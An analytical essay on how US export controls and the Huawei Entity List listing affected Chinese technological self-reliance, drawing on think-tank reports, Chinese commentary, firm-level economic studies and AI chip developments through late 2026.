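The companies mostly said that losing foreign chips would not hurt them much. iFlytek's chairman told employees that the company had a contingency plan and that "no power can stop us". Meiya Pico, a data recovery firm, assured investors that it could easily replace its foreign components with domestic ones. A Hikvision executive expected sales in the United States to keep shrinking but said the company's supply chain was largely unaffected. Companies in this position want to keep their shareholders and staff calm, so these statements are not much use as a measure of dependence. The chief executive of Dahua, another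 surveillance firm, said it bought only about 10 percent of its components from North America but had stockpiled enough of the "irreplaceable" ones to last through more than a year of sanctions, which shows that it still depended on them.

CSET reports that commentators disagreed about whether the listings would help or harm Chinese AI in the long run, but the two commentaries it describes are both pessimistic about the near term and optimistic about the long term. A post from Securities Times, a financial newspaper, warned that advanced devices needed imported chips and that Chinese algorithms were built on American algorithms. It concluded that China had "only one way to go", which was to develop its own AI chips. Tie Liu, a technology commentator, thought Nvidia's chips were better than Chinese ones and expected a "very painful" adjustment that would eventually help domestic chipmakers.

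The survey does not include a count of the articles found, so readers cannot tell how common this view was. CSET notes that Securities Times belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, but does not necessarily express the Party's views. Tie Liu was writing on a personal account.

### Self-reliance after the Huawei listing

Xi gave the official explanation for self-reliance in November 2018, before Washington listed Huawei. He told workers at a state-owned machinery company that advanced technology was getting harder to obtain abroad and that protectionism was "forcing us to travel the road of self-reliance". Adam Segal, an American scholar of Chinese technology policy, collects this and later speeches in *China's Move to Greater Self Reliance* (2021). In September 2020, weeks after the August rule closed off most of Huawei's remaining chip supply, Xi told scientists that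 China relied on imports for some critical devices, components and raw materials. That year Vice Premier Liu He, who would soon lead a task force on new kinds of chip, visited the defence-industry city of Mianyang and urged it to redouble its research on core technologies.

Speeches like these are the best evidence of what the leadership wanted officials to work on, but they don't reliably show how much it expected to achieve. Segal thinks Chinese leaders knew that complete self-reliance was unrealistic and wanted to become more self-reliant on their own terms.

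It is less clear how much of this was due to the sanctions. In June 2019, a month after the Huawei listing, Segal (2019) quoted the accusation that Washington's real aim was to "suppress the development of China's high-tech industries". But Segal observed that Beijing had been trying for years to escape its dependence on Western technology, through programmes such as Made in China 2025. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, similarly concluded in *U.S. Supply Chain* (2022) that American action against Chinese telecom companies and the Western response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led Beijing to speed up plans it already had.

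In January 2021, China's commerce ministry responded with measures against the "unjustified" use of foreign laws outside the countries that made them, and in June the legislature added a law against foreign sanctions. Under the ministry's measures, a Chinese company that loses money because another firm obeys such a foreign law can sue for compensation in a Chinese court. A foreign company could then face penalties in China if it stops selling chips to Huawei to comply with the American rules, or in the United States if it keeps selling. Segal suggests that some companies might avoid this conflict by removing American technology from their factories.

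Huawei began investing in its suppliers, taking stakes in more than twenty Chinese semiconductor companies in about a year and a half. These included makers of design tools, materials and production equipment. According to Segal, Chinese technology firms had often ignored or resisted official demands to use domestic technology before the sanctions, because they needed the best parts to compete abroad. The controls brought the firms' interests closer to the government's.

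Chinese scholars continued to disagree about how to become independent. Chen Jin, a professor at Tsinghua University, took nearly the opposite position to Li Guojie. In a panel discussion on Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, Chen said that innovation in China had followed demand for too long and should now start from basic research and core technology, with demand second. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chokepoint Consortium* describes Chen as an influential figure whom government and companies regularly consult, so his view was more than a private opinion, though officials did not necessarily share it.

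Lin Xueping, a writer on Chinese industry, doubts that a list of chokepoints is a good place to start. The Asymmetric, a newsletter, gives the example of ballpoint pens. In 2011 the science ministry launched a project to make the tiny steel balls in pen tips, which China imported. Five years and 60 million yuan later, a state-owned steelmaker succeeded, and its shares jumped by nearly 30 percent. But the new balls did not work well with the Swiss machines and imported inks that Chinese pen makers used, and the country reportedly still imports 80 percent of its pen balls. This supports Li's argument about buyers, because it shows that a laboratory can solve the technical problem while leaving the country almost as dependent on imports as before.

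### A different kind of list

By 2025 Beijing wanted its chipmakers to use entirely domestic equipment, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a goal that went well beyond the selective replacement Li proposed in 2018. Chinese engineers still acknowledged that the country was behind. Zhu's *Breakthrough path of high-end equipment manufacturing driven by independent innovation* (2025) drew on the development of a Chinese wafer stage, the part of a lithography machine that moves the silicon, and concluded that China's high-end equipment industry still lacked full control of its core technology. Zhu works on these machines at Tsinghua and was writing for other specialists in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which makes the admission more credible than a company's press release.

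Press releases have become harder to trust. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* explains that local governments, universities and firms gain funding and recognition from good news. They often announce it when tension with Washington is high. Others now say little. American Affairs reports that progress in chipmaking is now politically sensitive in China, so it is harder to find out how far Huawei and the toolmakers have got. A series as frank as the one in 2018 would probably be hard to publish today.

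State media have also begun telling foreign readers that export controls make it harder for poorer countries to get advanced technology. An August 2025 article in China Daily made this argument and attacked the "excessive securitization" of technology.

Some Chinese researchers want their own government to use such controls too. In June 2026 a team drafted a list of 63 technology sectors in which China could restrict exports to the United States and its allies, according to The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). The Star calls this a dramatic shift, and it contrasts sharply with the 35 chokepoints. But the list is only a proposal, and the idea behind it is several years old. Segal's 2021 article quotes Xi as saying that other countries' dependence on Chinese supply chains gives China a "powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against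 anyone who tries to cut it off.

China also still depends on US imports. Two months before the list of 63 appeared, Caixin Global's commentary *China's US Import Dependence Is Narrowing Unevenly* (2026) counted 158 categories of goods in which that dependence exceeded 30 percent.

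## Whether the sanctions advanced Chinese self-reliance

Chinese leaders wanted self-reliance well before 2018, so the sanctions could at most speed it up. People who think the sanctions did usually argue that the cutoffs alarmed the leadership, officials sought advice and spent money, companies turned to Chinese suppliers, and Chinese technology improved as a result.

### Advice to the leadership

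In April 2019 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a government research funder, asked scholars to study how the country could escape its chokepoints. It funded the work through an emergency programme for advising senior officials on current events. Michael Laha, who described the project for the Jamestown Foundation, connects it with the December 2018 arrest in Canada of Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou. Washington put Huawei on the Entity List about three weeks after the call for applications, so the listing cannot have prompted the call.

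Six lead scholars and dozens of researchers had one year and very little money for the work. Chen Jin, the Tsinghua professor who wanted innovation to start from basic research, led the main study with 250,000 yuan, or about $35,000. The five narrower studies got 160,000 yuan, apparently each, which would bring the total to about 1.05 million yuan. The project to make steel balls for ballpoint pens cost nearly sixty times that total.

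Chen and a co-author concluded that China could not solve the problem under its existing system of organising research, because government departments coordinated badly. They wanted a higher-level body to direct science and technology. In early 2023 China set up a Central Commission for Science and Technology, which fits that description fairly well.

Zhang Zhihe, a former business school dean at Shaanxi Normal University, led the study of chips and worked closely on it with two chipmakers, one of them the memory company YMTC. Zhang's team wanted the government to keep funding companies that could not yet pay for research out of profits. YMTC clearly stood to benefit from this recommendation, and in early 2023 it received $7 billion in state backing. The team also recommended training more specialists, having universities and companies work more closely together, and doing more basic research.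 In a later paper, Zhang and colleagues compared China with Japan, which gave in to American trade pressure and then stagnated for years. They thought self-reliance would prevent the same thing from happening to China.

According to a summary on the university's website, eight senior officials assessed the reports from Zhang's project, and a confidential one went to Vice Premier Liu He. The university had good reason to publicize this, but the claim is plausible. It is less clear whether the advice changed anything. Laha thinks officials were probably already considering many of these ideas and that the scholars only added support for them. For example, in February 2019, two months before the project began, the education ministry announced new research platforms of the kind Zhang later recommended.

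### Why companies changed suppliers

The argument that the sanctions changed companies' incentives is stronger. Lorand Laskai made an early version of it in Foreign Affairs in June 2019, a month after the Huawei listing. Laskai wrote that China's technology industry had taken up the Party's talk of self-reliance reluctantly, but that the American blacklistings had created a "powerful new consensus" behind it. Dan Wang, a technology analyst, argued in *China's Sputnik Moment* (2021) that the restrictions had threatened the survival of some of China's biggest companies and forced them to reinvent American technology they could no longer buy. Segal described the same change. If Wang is right, the restrictions gave Chinese suppliers the demanding customers Li Guojie had said they needed.

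Huawei's behaviour mostly fits this. American companies accounted for about a third of its spending in 2019 and for 33 of its 92 main suppliers, according to ITIF, a Washington think tank. Huawei has since claimed to have replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. Hubble, its arm for investing in suppliers, has put money into at least 100 start-ups.

But ITIF also reports that Huawei had been preparing since 2012, when the House committee published its investigation. Huawei was working on its own operating system by about 2014, and its stocks of raw materials grew by more than 86 percent in 2018. Hubble dates from shortly before the listing. So fear of sanctions had already moved Huawei some way toward self-reliance before they were imposed. This makes Huawei a poor test of Laskai and Wang's argument, which was about the industry as a whole, because few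 Chinese companies had that much warning or money.

A company that drops an American supplier doesn't necessarily turn to a Chinese one. Huawei replaced chip-testing machines from the American company Teradyne with machines from the Japanese company Advantest. Trade data show some sign of the same pattern. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that American chip exports fell significantly after unilateral US controls, while the European Union, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment. Making more of its own chips on Dutch and Japanese machines would reduce China's dependence on the United States but still leave it exposed if the Dutch and Japanese governments joined the controls.

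### State money after 2019

State support for Huawei became much larger and more direct after the sanctions. ITIF reports that the central and Shenzhen governments have given Huawei more than 215 billion yuan ($30 billion) to buy two chip plants and build at least three others. If that figure is right, it is about 25 times the grants Huawei reported for 2015 to 2019. According to American Affairs, Huawei is now at the centre of a network of roughly two thousand companies in the chip supply chain and about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography.

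Beijing also helped in other ways. In December 2019 the government told its agencies to phase out foreign hardware and software by 2022. In 2020 a group of private and state-backed investors bought Honor, Huawei's budget phone brand, for 100 billion yuan, which allowed Honor to import foreign chips again. In 2021 the state-owned operator China Mobile gave Huawei 60 percent of its contracts for 5G stations.

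The Honor sale would have made little sense without the sanctions. It is harder to attribute the other changes to them, since China was subsidising chips and favouring Huawei long before. The best evidence of a direct link comes from *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), which compared Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted companies. Listed companies whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial for export licences received more government subsidies after they were listed, while those whose suppliers could get licences case by case built up inventories instead.

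More money did not always mean more progress. In 2022 corruption investigations overtook the "Big Fund", China's main state investment fund for chips.

### Did the sanctions make Huawei stronger?

ITIF's *Backfire*, by Rodrigo Balbontin, makes the fullest case that the sanctions advanced Chinese self-reliance. Balbontin argues that Huawei is more innovative than before, that it has built products to replace American ones, and that American suppliers have lost sales as a result. The best example of these products is probably HarmonyOS, the operating system Huawei released in August 2019. It now runs on more than a billion devices, and Huawei has begun selling laptops with it instead of Microsoft Windows. Software was relatively easy to replace because Huawei's own engineers could write it without foreign manufacturing equipment.

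American officials have taken the opposite view. In 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called Chinese technology "years behind" and said the controls were working. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts her assessment with Dan Wang's more recent judgment that American restrictions have, on net, accelerated China's innovation drive.

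Balbontin's own figures support both sides, depending on the business:

| Huawei's share of | Before | Lowest point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| World smartphone shipments | 20% (2019) | Virtually zero | 4% (December 2024) |
| Chinese smartphone sales | 38% (2020) | About 5% (2021) | About 18% (April 2025) |
| World smartphone processors (HiSilicon) | 16% (mid-2020) | Zero (mid-2022) | 4% (early 2025) |

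The Chinese phone figures overstate Huawei's loss because its earlier share included Honor. Together the two brands averaged 29 percent of the Chinese market from 2022 to 2024. Outside China, Huawei's phone business has barely recovered. But its share of the telecom equipment market hardly changed, perhaps because network equipment sells in small numbers and Huawei had stockpiled chips for it.

China provided 59 percent of Huawei's revenue in 2019 and 71 percent in 2024. Balbontin writes that over those years Huawei's revenue rose by 4 percent in China and fell by 7 percent abroad, but these numbers fit the change in shares only if they are annual rates. In that case, Huawei lost about 30 percent of its foreign revenue, after inflation, and made up for it in China.

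Huawei spent 59.6 billion yuan on research in 2015, 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang. Spending therefore grew about 19 percent a year before the listing and 12 percent a year after it. Research took up a much larger share of revenue after the sanctions. Balbontin counts this as a sign of greater effort, but the share rose partly because sales had fallen.

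Phone processors are a good measure of what Huawei lost and gained. In 2018 HiSilicon designed a 7-nanometre processor (smaller numbers mean newer generations), and TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, made it. Huawei could not get a 7-nanometre processor made in China until 2023, by which time TSMC's other customers had moved on to newer generations. Laha noted in 2023 that experts disagreed about how much of a domestic breakthrough the new chip was. Even so, Huawei could now get a fairly advanced processor without TSMC.

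ITIF would reply that Washington set out to cripple Huawei and failed. Balbontin thinks sanctions might have worked in the late 2000s or early 2010s but came too late. This is a fair criticism of the officials who wanted to destroy the company, but it doesn't show that the controls made Huawei stronger, because the relevant comparison is with how Huawei would have done without them. Balbontin half concedes this, since one of the scenarios behind the estimate of American losses assumes that an unsanctioned Huawei would have grown as fast as its Western competitors.

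Balbontin estimates that American suppliers lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. A third of Huawei's operating costs used to go to American suppliers, and Balbontin assumed that 15 percent still did under the controls. Anecdotal evidence suggested 5 to 10 percent, so this assumption makes the estimated loss smaller. Balbontin calculated four versions, with faster or slower growth for Huawei, and with or without a plan by Huawei to drop American suppliers by 2027 even without the controls.

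The result is a plausible estimate of what Huawei would have bought, but it probably overstates what American companies lost, because it doesn't seem to subtract their extra sales to other customers. When Huawei's phone business collapsed, people bought phones from Honor and Xiaomi instead, and many of those contained American chips. The Teradyne case is more convincing, since the sale went to a Japanese rival. ITIF wants the United States to apply export controls only together with allies.

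### Comparisons with similar companies

Huawei is one company, and an unusual one. Several economists have studied larger groups of Chinese firms on the Entity List, comparing how these firms changed after listing with how similar unlisted firms changed over the same years.

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, followed 149 listed firms. Listing reduced their revenue by 58 percent on average, their total assets by 36 percent and their workforce by 33 percent, but had no significant effect on their solvency. The researchers, who work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, conclude that the list makes firms smaller without putting them out of business. The evidence that firms stay in business is weak, because the sample included only firms with three years of data after listing, which leaves out most of those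 that failed. The data also don't show whether a firm moved its business into a new company that was not on the list. A sale like Honor's would count as a loss even though Chinese factories were still making the phones.

Listing also seems to have hurt some firms' research. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), found that the 182 listed firms it identified in a patent database applied for 9.9 percent fewer patents after listing, or 14.0 percent fewer when adjusted for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors; the others, if anything, applied for more patents.

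Other studies find the opposite. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies traded on mainland Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and finds that being placed on the Entity List increased their patents and research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that research spending relative to firm size rose by 16.58 percent in the year after a firm was added to the list.

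Hayakawa and Yang have a good explanation for at least the second of these. They found that the listed firms' assets fell while their research spending did not change significantly. A firm that shrinks while its research budget stays the same becomes more research-intensive without doing more research. This does not settle the disagreement over patents, which may come from the choice of firms. Cao and colleagues' main results cover firms listed between 2013 and 2019, before some of the largest waves of listings.

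The best-designed study examines an older rule, the 2007 US restriction on exports to China of certain goods with military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18, so Liu, Liu and colleagues could compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group increased research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese companies that supplied them with the restricted goods applied for more than four times as many patents in the relevant technologies.

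These large effects are the strongest evidence that export controls can stimulate innovation in the target country. But the 2007 rule was much milder than an Entity List decision. It restricted particular goods for military use, and Chinese firms could still buy other American products and work with American engineers. Patents are also an imperfect measure of self-reliance, since a firm can patent an invention it cannot manufacture.

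The studies agree most about suppliers. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that around the announcement of new sanctions listings, shares in the listed firms' Chinese suppliers gained 3.48 percent and shares in their American suppliers lost 2.93 percent, after adjusting for general market movements. The Chinese suppliers also innovated more afterward. Cao and colleagues similarly found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply sanctioned technologies, but a decline in the fields that use them. So a sanction can hurt the company it targets and still help China become more self-reliant, because the company replaces lost imports with orders from Chinese suppliers.

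It is less clear that private firms led the response, as Laskai and Wang would expect them to. The increase in innovation after the 2007 rule was concentrated among firms not owned by the state, but Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that state-owned firms led the increase after the recent listings.

### AI chips in late 2026

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, claims that they now outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei admits that Nvidia's Chinese sales are hard to measure. The next model, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought the training version forward by nine months but acknowledges that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

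Ascend's sales are not good evidence of its quality, because Washington has kept Nvidia's best chips out of the Chinese market since 2022. Those controls apply to China as a whole, so they did more than the sanctions on Huawei to give Ascend its opening. Huawei still trails Nvidia's top chips, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart 2026) roughly estimates that the Ascend 910C has 60 to 70 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, when running language models. On one common measure of speed, it has about a seventh of the performance of the much newer B300. Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting very many of them, which worsens the shortage of manufacturing capacity.

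Chinese chipmakers are nevertheless selling more than ever. SMIC, the largest, had record revenue of $9.3 billion in 2025, up 16 percent, according to AI Productivity's *Chinese Chip Firms Post Record Revenue as US Export Curbs Fuel Self-Sufficiency*. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese makers of chip equipment are gaining market share. It concludes that the controls limit China's access to the most advanced technology in the short term but make its push for independence more urgent and unified.

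Beijing itself now restricts imports of American AI chips. In January 2026 Washington made it easier to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and later approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. Kress gave no reason, but Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports and that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Washington had also issued new export rules the day before Kress spoke, so Beijing's policy may not be the only reason.

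This complicates Wang's argument about incentives. Chinese internet companies bought American chips when both governments let them. Several of the largest had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months, and they presumably would have bought many more if allowed. Washington's controls gave Chinese companies an incentive to buy domestic chips, and Beijing maintained that incentive after Washington relaxed the controls.
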